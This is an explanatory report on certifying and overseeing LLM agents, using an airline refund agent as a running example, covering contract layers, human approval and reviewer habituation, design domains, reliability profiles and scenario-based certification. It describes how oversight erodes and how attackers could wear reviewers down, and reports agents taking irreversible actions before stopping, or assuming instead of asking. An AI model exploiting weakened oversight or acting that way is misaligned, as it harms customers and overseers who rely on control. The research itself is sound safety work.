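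Each layer has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an example close to the airline's. If a policy service supplies valid authorisation, the agent will issue refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit, the guarantee no longer applies. Bensalem and colleagues link their layers so that each layer's guarantee satisfies the next layer's assumption.

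### How the layers' guarantees combine

If each of three layers holds with probability 0.99, all three hold with probability at least 0.97. Each layer fails at most 1% of the time, so even if the failures never overlap, at least one layer fails at most 3% of the time. In general,

chance that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

This formula doesn't require the layers to fail independently. At 500 requests a day, a 0.97 chance that every layer works still allows an average of 15 requests a day on which at least one layer fails.

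For the care robot, Bensalem and colleagues assign the three layers illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give an overall minimum of 0.77. If poor sensors reduce the second layer's probability to 0.75, the minimum falls to 0.62. Improving the other two layers to 0.99 raises the minimum only to 0.73, so strong layers can't make up for a weak one.

They also propose a tighter limit that adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together, but the formula is wrong. In their example, it gives a minimum of 0.830, which is higher than the exact value of 0.826 they calculate from the same figures. The formula omits a correction for cases in which all three layers fail. Adding back only two of the three pairs gives a valid minimum of 0.81.

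When layers tend to fail together, the effect depends on whether they are all necessary or check for the same mistake. If all three layers are necessary and they fail on the same 1% of requests, all three hold 99% of the time, which is above the minimum of 97%. But if two of the airline's checks look for the same mistake, shared failures remove most of the benefit of having both. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of wrong refunds. If they fail independently, both miss 1%. With the overlap measured in those tasks, both would miss about 9.5%. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not clearly reduce it further.

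### Open problems and other views

Bensalem and colleagues admit that nobody can yet calculate these probabilities reliably for a real agent. One reason is that an agent's steps depend on one another, as discussed earlier. Another is that combining uncertain estimates from several layers makes the result even more uncertain. If several layers use the same language model, one fault can affect them all.

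A second problem is that a contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would like guarantees that weaken gradually as conditions move away from those assumed. That requires measuring how far apart two situations are. Engineers can do this for speed or temperature, but nobody has a comparable measure for the meaning of a customer's request. The researchers' design also covers only one agent at a time, and its first layer doesn't check messages from other agents.

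Bensalem and colleagues see training the model itself to behave safely as a useful addition, but they doubt that it can replace separate checks, because a company would still need something it can certify. They agree that yes-or-no guarantees are preferable to probabilities where such guarantees are possible, but they think a whole system that includes a language model and an uncertain environment can only have probabilities. The airline can have both a guaranteed limit on the size of a refund and an estimated rate of wrong refunds.

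Three layers of checks also take time, so Bensalem and colleagues limit their proposal to agents that can tolerate the delay. They concede that a layer that blocked every action could receive a perfect safety certificate.

### What a rule can miss

A rule has to refer to something that software can check. Software can easily check "refund at most $200", and it can check "refund only cancelled flights" if the database records cancellations correctly. It can't check a rule to "put things right for the customer". In the case of the teacher with 30 pupils, the airline has to decide whether a coach counts as a replacement for the flight before software can enforce that decision.

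Changing conditions can also make a correct rule wrong. Suppose the airline's payment system counts in cents, so the programmer writes the $200 cap as 20,000. If the system later switches to dollars and nobody changes the rule, the agent can refund up to $20,000. The airline therefore has to retest its limits whenever it changes a system they depend on.

Actions that are harmless separately can also do damage together. The airline's rules might allow the agent to move a passenger from a cancelled flight to a later one, and also to refund the fare for a cancelled flight. If the agent does both, the passenger gets a free trip. The airline can add a rule against refunding a fare after rebooking the passenger, but only if someone foresees the problem. With only three tools, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten calls, before counting different bookings and amounts. A programmer can verify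 the limit on each refund without examining these sequences. To rule out every harmful combination, however, the airline would first have to define what counts as harm.

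## Does human approval keep an agent within its limits?

Human approval prevents only the mistakes that reviewers catch, and reviewers tend to catch fewer as they approve more requests. Companies still rely on it because a person can settle questions that a software rule can't, such as whether a coach counts as a replacement for the teacher's cancelled flight.

### Three places for a person

A company can have a person approve each action in advance, have the agent call a person when it is unsure, or tell a person afterwards what the agent did.

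When a reviewer must approve an agent's actions in advance, the remaining error rate is the agent's own error rate times the share of errors the reviewer misses. If the airline's clerk catches 70% of the agent's ten wrong refunds a day, rather than the 90% assumed earlier, three go out and the error rate falls from 2% to 0.6%. This limit holds only while the clerk keeps catching 70%, and it covers only actions the agent submits for approval. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the clerk has no payment to approve, so the refusal goes straight to the customer.

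If the agent calls a person only when it is unsure, the limit on its errors depends on whether it is unsure about the requests it would get wrong. Suppose it passes 50 of the 500 requests to a clerk, including six of the ten it would get wrong. Even if the clerk handles all 50 perfectly, four wrong refunds still go out. Current agents' confidence ratings are often poor at distinguishing successes from failures. Hsu and colleagues consider the handover to a person the main risk, because people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged.

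A person who learns of an agent's actions only afterwards can't prevent the first mistake but can stop the agent from repeating it. If the agent misreads a clause and pays five wrong refunds a day, up to 35 can go out before a thorough weekly check finds them. A clerk who reads 20 random requests a day would need more than five days, on average, to find the first one. The airline must also still be able to reverse the wrong refunds the clerk finds.

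### How companies and users supervise agents

In 2025 most companies had people supervise their agents closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they check results, 74% relied on people and 52% used an AI model as a judge, often both. Some teams sent experts the answers for which the judge model's confidence was lowest, plus a random sample of the rest.

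The first of those shares is based on 31 answers, so from sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues also recruited through their professional networks and events for agent developers, and they finished collecting data in November 2025, several generations of models ago.

Users of programming agents rely less on step-by-step approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to 9% of the agent's turns. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. However, an interruption is not evidence that the user would notice a hidden mistake, and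 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The same study looked at nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, but the share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed the work later.

Some companies may have become more cautious in 2026. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports on two surveys by the technology site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share that allowed some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

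The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with such agents. The two surveys had different, self-selected respondents, so they don't show that any company changed its mind. The August survey also had more respondents with the final say over AI purchases. Plumb points out that the share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%, but a fall this large in one month could still be due to who chose to answer.

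### Why reviewers stop checking

In a 1983 article on the "ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that when a machine takes over routine work, people become supervisors and lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. An airline clerk who no longer works out refunds, for example, will gradually forget the exceptions in the policy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues connect her argument with later experiments in which people monitored reliable systems less closely and lost track of what highly automated ones were doing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents affect people in the same way, and that their developers tell users to check the output but give them few means of doing so.

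A good agent makes the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because almost every careful check proves unnecessary. At an error rate of 2%, a clerk reviewing refunds sees 49 correct ones for every wrong one.

Approval requests can also leave out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Similarly, a clerk who sees only "refund $140" can't tell whether the airline cancelled the flight, and has to guess whether to approve the refund.

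### Experiments on reviewers of agents' work

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's program contained an error that the supplied tests didn't reveal, and the participants knew that those tests covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 errors, or 39%. They handed over the other 43 programs with the error still in them, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of those.

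Most participants checked the agent's work, but often in a way that could not expose the error. One program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its own work, would not necessarily reveal this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence of the error in only 35 and misread it in five of those.

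The 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of them in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Self-described beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people, so the gap is uncertain.

The catch rate was much lower in a larger test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one approval request partway through the session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check using an AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

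The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing approval requests with the automated check. In the published counts, the check let 116 dangerous commands through, and people blocked six of those. Requiring human approval as well would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

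In everyday use, people also approve agents' work more often as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code in public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Reviewers did not become more lenient towards code written by people.

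Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who trusted the agents for good reason would approve more but inspect just as closely. The fall in comments only weakly supports that view, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that the agents may have improved.

Reviewers can also adopt an agent's judgement without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts an agent that favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip, at each of four decisions. The analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time, but only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices afterwards. Neither option was wrong, so the analysts missed no errors. But if the airline's agent recommends a full refund for the teacher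 on Monday and half a refund for a similar group on Tuesday, a clerk will probably approve both, which would leave the agent's inconsistency in place.

Supervision helps in some settings. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Ending the task is a sensible way to protect one purchase, but at an airline it would leave many customers without an answer.

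### How to tell whether approval is real

Hsu and colleagues would judge human approval by records of how reviewers use it, not by the software's settings. They look at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the approval screen shows the specific item the action will affect. If the records show that reviewers approve reflexively, Hsu and colleagues would assess the agent as if it worked without step-by-step approval.

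Review time is useful mainly for identifying approvals given without a proper check. A clerk who approves a refund in two seconds has not read the booking, but one who takes a minute may have been answering the phone. Review time also has to be measured from when the clerk opens the request. Yu and colleagues measured from when the agent submitted its code. The typical wait rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code spent longer in a queue, and comments became rarer over the same period. In the programming experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but some of the extra time was spent making the repair.

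Rejection rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command, and Anthropic suspects that many click without reading. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do exercise judgement over larger decisions. Yet if only 3% of commands deserved rejection, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. At the airline, a perfect clerk would reject 2% of proposals, and a clerk who catches 70% of errors would reject 1.4%. The airline can't tell from the rejection rate which clerk it has, because it doesn't know the agent's error rate on those days. Edits are harder to make by reflex than approvals, but the software has to allow them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Amazon Web Services, which offers both a plain confirmation and a mode that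 lets the person change an action's details before it runs.

Planted errors avoid this problem because the airline knows how many there are. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting harmless but wrong proposals and intercepting them before they take effect. Suppose the airline plants 100 wrong refunds over 50 days and its clerks catch 70. The 95% interval for the catch rate is about 60% to 78%, so a 2% error rate before review would fall to between 0.4% and 0.8% after it. That range applies only to errors like the planted ones. If the airline plants $190 refunds on $20 fares, it will learn little about whether clerks notice a misread clause.

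Planting errors can also change the behaviour being measured. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden error. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that alertness fades quickly. If alertness does fade quickly, an airline that tells clerks about each planted error immediately and plants the next one soon afterwards will overestimate their usual catch rate. Feedback may still be worth giving, because the share of hidden errors participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three programs did, though practice may explain some of the rise.

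### The airline's clerks in a storm

A catch rate measured on ordinary days may not hold in a storm, when volume and errors rise together. Suppose the storm brings 2,000 requests, its mix of group bookings raises the agent's error rate to 8.6%, as in the earlier example, and every error is a wrong refund. One clerk working an eight-hour shift would have 14 seconds per request, down from 58 on an ordinary day. The last column uses a lower catch rate of 30%, chosen for illustration.

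| | Ordinary day | Storm, catch rate unchanged | Storm, catch rate falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Agent's error rate | 2% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Wrong refunds proposed | 10 | 172 | 172 |
| Share caught | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Wrong refunds paid | 3 | 52 | 120 |
| Share of requests with a wrong refund | 0.6% | 2.6% | 6.0% |

The number of wrong refunds paid rises 40-fold, although volume rises only fourfold. An attacker could produce similar conditions on purpose. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

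Sending more actions to a reviewer can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second is more likely to let a dangerous action through. Its results come from modelling rather than tests on people, but they fit the decline that Anthropic measured after 50 requests. In a response to a US government consultation, Microsoft argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a reviewer.

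The airline could apply this by having its clerk check only disrupted group bookings. In the storm's mix, 1,200 routine requests produce 12 errors and 800 group requests produce 160. If the clerk reviews 500 of the group requests and still catches 70% of their 100 errors, 30 get through. The airline pays routine refunds without review and holds the other 300 group requests until the next day. Including the 12 routine errors, it then pays 42 wrong refunds during the storm instead of 120. For this to work, the software must treat an unanswered approval request as a refusal, so that no group refund goes out just because the clerk ran out of time.

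## Can an agent be certified for a declared set of conditions?

A company can state the conditions in which its agent should work, test the agent in those conditions and sign the result. In 2026 two groups published detailed designs for such a certificate. Neither has yet shown that certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones.

### From motorways to office work

Both designs draw on the operational design domain, a concept from automated driving. A developer might declare that a car can drive itself on motorways, by day and in dry weather. Engineers test it in those conditions, and if rain starts, the car has to hand control to the driver or stop safely. The tests give no assurance about other conditions. As Khlaaf points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city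 roads or in a storm.

Khlaaf proposed applying the same idea to AI systems in general. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to assess them all, so she would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The assessor would describe the application, the people involved, the parts of the system where harm could arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake.

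She also distinguishes safety from doing what the designer intended. If the airline's refund policy illegally excludes some passengers, an agent could follow the policy perfectly, pass every test and still harm those passengers.

A domain can also include limits on what an agent is permitted to do. Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor, though hospital policy bans it from the corridor at certain hours. Once the robot acts outside its domain, none of the guarantees about its later behaviour apply.

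Domains are harder to describe for agents than for cars. A fairly short list of conditions, such as road type, weather, light and speed, covers much of what matters for a car, and sensors or a map can check most of them. The conditions that matter for the airline's agent are what customers want, how they phrase it, what they have booked and which law applies, and no sensor can measure whether a request is ordinary.

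Hsu and colleagues list 52 possible uses of agents in financial services alone, from loan underwriting to employee services. Each use varies with the customers, the sensitivity of the data, the cost of failure and the jurisdiction. If each of these four factors had only three possible values, there would be 4,212 domains (52 × 3⁴). The researchers therefore propose a standard form for describing a domain and leave each institution to fill it in.

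A model's general test scores can't replace this work. In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) doubt that general performance, however good, can validate one company's agent, because the model's training data does not cover that company's private circumstances.

McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, argue that any claim about reliability requires a list of supported tasks and contexts. Their ladder is a series of tests, applied to one task at a time. An agent first has to show that it can do the task, then that it stays within its supported tasks. Testers would check how it handles confidential data, unusual circumstances and attacks only after it had passed those two tests.

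Thorough tests for thousands of tasks would cost too much, so McGregor and colleagues would build them only for tasks that agents already do well in research benchmarks. In December 2025 they judged that agents were not yet good enough at airline booking. Agents have improved since, but even GPT-5.5 was inconsistent on Princeton's airline tasks.

### Adding frequencies to the list of conditions

As the storm example showed, a failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs, which a list of conditions leaves out. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, therefore proposes adding probabilities to the description of a domain. An engineer specifies how often each condition occurs and how conditions depend on one another, as temperature depends on the season. Software then calculates the probability of every combination and draws test cases in those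 proportions. The engineer can also calculate how many tests a quality target requires. For example, if a tenth of the airline's requests arrive during storms, a tenth of its test cases should come from storms, and the agent's overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1.95% + 0.1 × 8.6% = 2.6%.

Wiesbrock developed his method for driverless trains that have to detect obstacles. The description covers weather, tracks, signals and road crossings, and engineers can measure how often most of these occur. The airline could also measure how often group bookings and storms occur, but it has no records for estimating how often customers will ask for something new.

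### The claim in an Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues published the more detailed of the two designs, the Agent Reliability Profile, as a working draft in September 2026. Hsu is a former head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and half of the draft's authors work with MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The draft is about financial services, though its authors think the approach could work elsewhere.

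A company that issues a Profile claims that one deployment works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated domain, for stated classes of action and under stated controls. In symbols, the scope of the claim for a deployment D is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the autonomy tier, O the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and C the controls. If the agent acts outside any of these, the claim no longer holds. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to an international body that monitors financial stability, makes the same case for limited claims with an expiry date over a general claim that a system is "safe".

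There are five autonomy tiers. They differ in what the agent does and in who takes over when it can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but takes no action | Nobody needs to, because a person does the task |
| T1 | Carries out single actions that a person requests | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person's approval for every important action | The person |
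| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when it meets a defined hazard | A person, after a handover |
| T4 | Acts without approval, within limits that software enforces | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |

An agent is "unprofiled" if nobody has specified its limits or what happens when it can't continue. A higher tier does not always mean more risk. Hsu and colleagues think a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

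They sort actions into twelve classes, roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Class | Example | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Search a policy | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Calculate a score | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write an email for someone to send | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Pass a case to a specialist | Fully |
| A5 Write internal records | Add a case note | Yes |
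| A6 Commit internal changes | Close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hardly |
| A8 Transact within limits | Make a trade that it can still cancel | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a payment | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and the filing has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it can increase other risks |
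| A12 Create or empower agents | Give another agent credentials | It can multiply the effects of other actions |

A company can sometimes move an action into a safer class. If the airline's payment system holds each refund for an hour and a clerk can cancel it in that time, the refund looks more like A8 than A9.

The last part of the claim is the set of controls. Hsu and colleagues list 55, such as spending caps, approval steps, logs and a tested off switch, and let the company choose among them. The Profile records that choice, and an assessor then checks whether the chosen controls are in place. The assessor might find, for example, that a company's policy gives an agent read-only access but the agent's credentials also let it change records.

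### Minimum results and levels of evidence

Every Profile has "floors", which are conditions the agent must meet however good its average performance is. In the draft's example of an agent that examines possible financial crime, one floor is never inventing facts in a report. If the agent does, the company can't issue the Profile. The draft leaves most numerical thresholds open.

The evidence behind a Profile can have three levels:

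- **Level 1, asserted:** the company compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, without running the agent.
- **Level 2, validated:** the company tests the agent in its own environment.
- **Level 3, verified:** a qualified independent assessor runs those tests.

The level can differ between autonomy, domain, actions and controls, and the lowest of the four becomes the headline level. Suppose an outside assessor has tested the airline's permissions and controls (Level 3 for actions and controls), the airline itself has tested how its agent hands requests to clerks (Level 2 for autonomy), and the domain description rests on company documents alone (Level 1). The headline level is then 1. This rule stops a company from using a thorough check of its refund cap to make an untested domain look well tested. The domain will probably often have the lowest level, since a $200 cap is much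 easier to test than a description of everything customers may ask.

A separate "benchmarked" flag lets buyers compare agents from different companies. An agent earns it by going through hidden, changing scenarios in a shared test environment. That environment will differ from the one where the company runs the agent, so the flag does not raise the Profile's level. Hsu and colleagues expect it to be the most expensive part to build. MLCommons develops benchmarks and so has an interest in their use, although the authors argue that its nonprofit status reduces commercial conflicts.

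### A short Profile for the airline

The airline could fill in a Profile like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | The model version, scaffold, policy text and three tools in use on 1 December; the head of customer service is responsible |
| Autonomy | T3: the agent handles whole requests and passes doubtful ones to a clerk |
| Domain | Individual and group bookings on the airline's own flights, in English, on ordinary days and during storms |
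| Permitted actions | Look up bookings (A1), calculate refunds (A2), pass requests to a clerk (A4), change bookings (A6), reply to customers (A7), refund up to $200 (A9) |
| Prohibited actions | Larger refunds and all other classes |
| Controls | One refund per request, $5,000 in refunds a day, a check of the flight's status in the database, a log of every tool call |
| Floors | No attempt to exceed the refund cap; at most 1% of routine requests and 1% of group requests mishandled, at 95% confidence; a clerk receives at least 95% of test requests from outside the domain |
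| Out of scope | Other airlines' flights, other languages, tickets sold by travel agencies |
| Validity | One month, or until the model, scaffold, policy or tools change |

The agent in the storm example would not get this Profile. It fails on 20% of disrupted group bookings, far above the 1% limit, although it handles about 98% of requests correctly on an ordinary day.

The airline would then have to improve the agent or declare a smaller domain. It could exclude disrupted groups and send them to its clerks. That would be easy on an ordinary day, with 25 such requests, but in a storm 800 of the 2,000 requests would come from disrupted groups. The agent would keep its Profile, while the airline would lose the agent's help when it needed help most. Anyone comparing two certified agents should therefore check how much of the work each domain excludes.

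### Test scenarios from an industry's rules

The rival design tries to generate the tests automatically. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) starts from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules, and uses it to derive an "operational envelope" with five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, the safety conditions it must always meet, the regulations that apply, and one of four levels of autonomy.

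One example is an agent that helps a US financial company comply with anti-money-laundering rules. It may flag transactions and file reports, but it may not approve loans, and it must never tell customers that it has reported them.

The generator then goes through the ontology and, for each regulation, writes at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should catch a violation. If a rule has a numerical threshold, such as the $10,000 above which US banks must report cash transactions, the generator adds cases just above and just below it. It also writes attacks aimed at each permitted action. For the airline, it might write requests for refunds of $199 and $201 and a message from a customer pretending to be a manager.

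An AI judge marks the agent's answers. If the agent passes at least 95% of the scenarios, it receives a "Trust Certificate" with the verdict "approved". If it passes 80% to 95%, it is "conditional" and needs a person's permission to go live, and below 80% it is "rejected". A digital signature ties the certificate to one version of the code, model and ontology, so changing any of them voids the certificate.

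Tuan and Sanyal give an example of what such tests might catch, from a Vietnamese bank. During a trial, an agent that checked new customers missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The simulated tests traced the problem to a name-conversion rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. But most of the system is still a proposal, including the software that would block uncertified agents.

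### The pilot

The pilot tested how well the scenarios covered an industry's rules. Tuan and Sanyal had the model Claude Sonnet 4 write scenarios for US fintech, insurance and healthcare and for Vietnamese banking and insurance. They compared four ways of instructing it, each of which produced three sets of 30 scenarios per industry, for a total of 1,800 scenarios. They had a checklist of 25 legal requirements for each industry, and they also deliberately built five faults into agents.

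| What the model received | Requirements covered | Faults detected when run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry only | 40.6% | 48% |
| Five kinds of user and six kinds of situation (personas) | 33.1% | 53% |
| Passages of text taken from the ontology | 44.6% | 57% |
| The full structured ontology | 48.3% | 40% |

The ontology's lead over personas was unlikely to be due to chance. Its leads over the other two methods were no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which make a chance difference more likely to turn up. The result therefore doesn't show that an ontology's structure helps more than plain text with the same content. In Vietnamese banking, plain passages covered 57% of requirements and the ontology covered 49%.

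The ontology also kept its lead over personas when two other models, Gemma and Qwen, wrote the scenarios, although its coverage fell to 40.3% and 30.1%, respectively. Tuan and Sanyal take the continued lead as evidence that the advantage comes from the method and not from one model's knowledge.

The faults matter more to a company that wants a certificate, since the certificate should keep faulty agents out. Here the ontology did worst with Claude and better with the other two models, at 51% and 56%. The pilot found no significant advantage in writing scenarios that would reveal the faults, but with 25 faults it could have missed a moderate advantage.

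Claude Sonnet 4 also judged all the results, including those for its own scenarios. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist, and founded the company whose platform uses the method. Tuan and Sanyal disclose all this and report the unfavourable comparisons. They say that using a fixed judge kept the measurements consistent. They plan to bring in outside legal experts and judges from other AI companies.

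### Approval on half the rules

The pilot's coverage of 48.3% means its scenarios tested about 12 of an industry's 25 requirements. An agent could break the other 13 every time and still pass every scenario. Passing would not be enough for approval under Tuan and Sanyal's design, which also requires scenarios for at least 95% of the applicable rules.

The researchers withheld 30% of the ontology's rules from the generator so that it could not simply reproduce the answers. The method might do better with more scenarios, because 30 are few for 25 requirements. But more scenarios would not help with a rule missing from the ontology, and the researchers acknowledge that such a gap would create a blind spot in every test.

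The 95% pass mark is also weak because it ignores which scenarios an agent fails. An agent that passes 29 of 30 scores 96.7% and is approved, even if the one it fails is a bank's sanctions check. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem with their floors. Tuan and Sanyal call their thresholds illustrative and say that nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. No agent in their pilot reached 95%.

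### Can an agent tell that it has left its domain?

A certificate for stated conditions is of little use if the agent keeps working outside them. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose testing whether an agent recognises the limits of its domain and stops there. For example, a market research agent should refuse to handle demands for collateral from traders.

Agents have been poor at a closely related skill, stopping when they should not proceed. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should complete one task in each pair. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two conflicting records, means that it should refuse or ask. A pair counts only if the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored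 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should.

Some agents, asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable seat was available. They then stopped and told the customer, who was left without a flight. A tester who read only the final message would have seen a sensible refusal, but Liu and colleagues caught the failure because they also checked the tool calls.

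*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports similar behaviour on programming and database tasks with missing or contradictory information. Agents that could ask a person for clarification rarely did so at the right time, and tended to make confident assumptions instead.

Neither test measures exactly how well an agent recognises requests from outside its domain, since a request can be unclear and still lie within the domain. Liu and colleagues also ran each task only once per model, and stronger models have come out since. If the airline's agent recognised 60% of requests from outside its domain, and ten such requests came in a day, it would handle four a day to which the Profile does not apply, or about 120 over the Profile's one-month life.

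Software can help where the boundary depends on recorded facts. The airline can automatically check whether a flight is its own and whether a travel agency sold the ticket, and send requests outside the boundary to a clerk before the agent sees them. It can't automatically screen out a request that looks ordinary but raises a question its policy doesn't cover.

### How long a certificate would last

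In both of Hsu and colleagues' worked examples, the Profile expires after one month. A Profile also becomes void if the company extends the domain, permits a more serious class of action, removes an important control, gives the agent new access, or changes the model or scaffold in a way that could alter the tested behaviour. Smaller changes may need only a partial retest.

Suppose such changes come at random, once every three weeks on average, and a full retest takes a week. The airline then has a valid Profile only when nothing has changed in the past week, which is true about 72% of the time (e^(−1/3)). If the retest takes one day, this rises to 95%. The airline can avoid most of these gaps by testing each new version before it goes live, but not if the supplier changes the model without warning. Benthall and Clark conclude that a company that depends on someone else's model has to audit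 it continuously.

Frequent voiding also limits how low an error rate the evidence can support. Even if clerks checked all 15,000 requests in a month and found no mistakes, the rule of three would support an upper limit of only 1 mistake in 5,000 requests.

For agents built on a shared platform, one fault can void many certificates. Hsu and colleagues would let these agents' Profiles rely on a Profile for the platform, so if any agent exceeded the platform's limits, all of their Profiles would become void at once. The researchers acknowledge that this concentrates risk. For ordinary updates, they propose recording which agents use which components, so that a change voids only the Profiles that depend on the changed component.

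The voiding rules mainly cover changes a company makes to its own deployment. A new law, or a trick that spreads among customers, could raise the agent's failure rate even if its configuration stayed the same. Hsu and colleagues rely on monitoring and the expiry date to catch such changes, and accept that some risk remains between checks.

### Do certified agents fail less?

Nobody has the data to answer this yet. Hsu and colleagues still have to compile Profiles for real deployments, and one of their open questions is which measures in a Profile best predict incidents.

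A convincing comparison of certified and uncertified agents would need many deployments. Suppose 10% of uncertified deployments have a serious incident each year, and certification halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would have to follow more than 400 deployments of each kind for a year. They would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek certification, because those companies' agents might fail less often even if certification had no effect.

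Tuan and Sanyal propose a public registry that links each certified version to its test evidence, and want to calibrate their pass marks against incident rates. Hsu and colleagues start with a more modest goal, to find out whether companies that test their own agents will discover unexpected faults, such as a control that is documented but not in place or permissions broader than the policy allows. A company could fix such faults straight away, even if the Profile turned out not to predict incidents. The researchers also say the programme need not go on to its later stages if Profiles prove expensive to produce or do not help anyone make decisions.

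## What do regulators, standards bodies and insurers require?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the US banking agencies require a company to show how often its agent fails. The EU will require tests of some AI systems from December 2027. US bank supervisors ask about agents in their examinations but have set no binding standard for them. Companies can already be certified under an international standard, but it covers how they manage AI, not how well their agents work.

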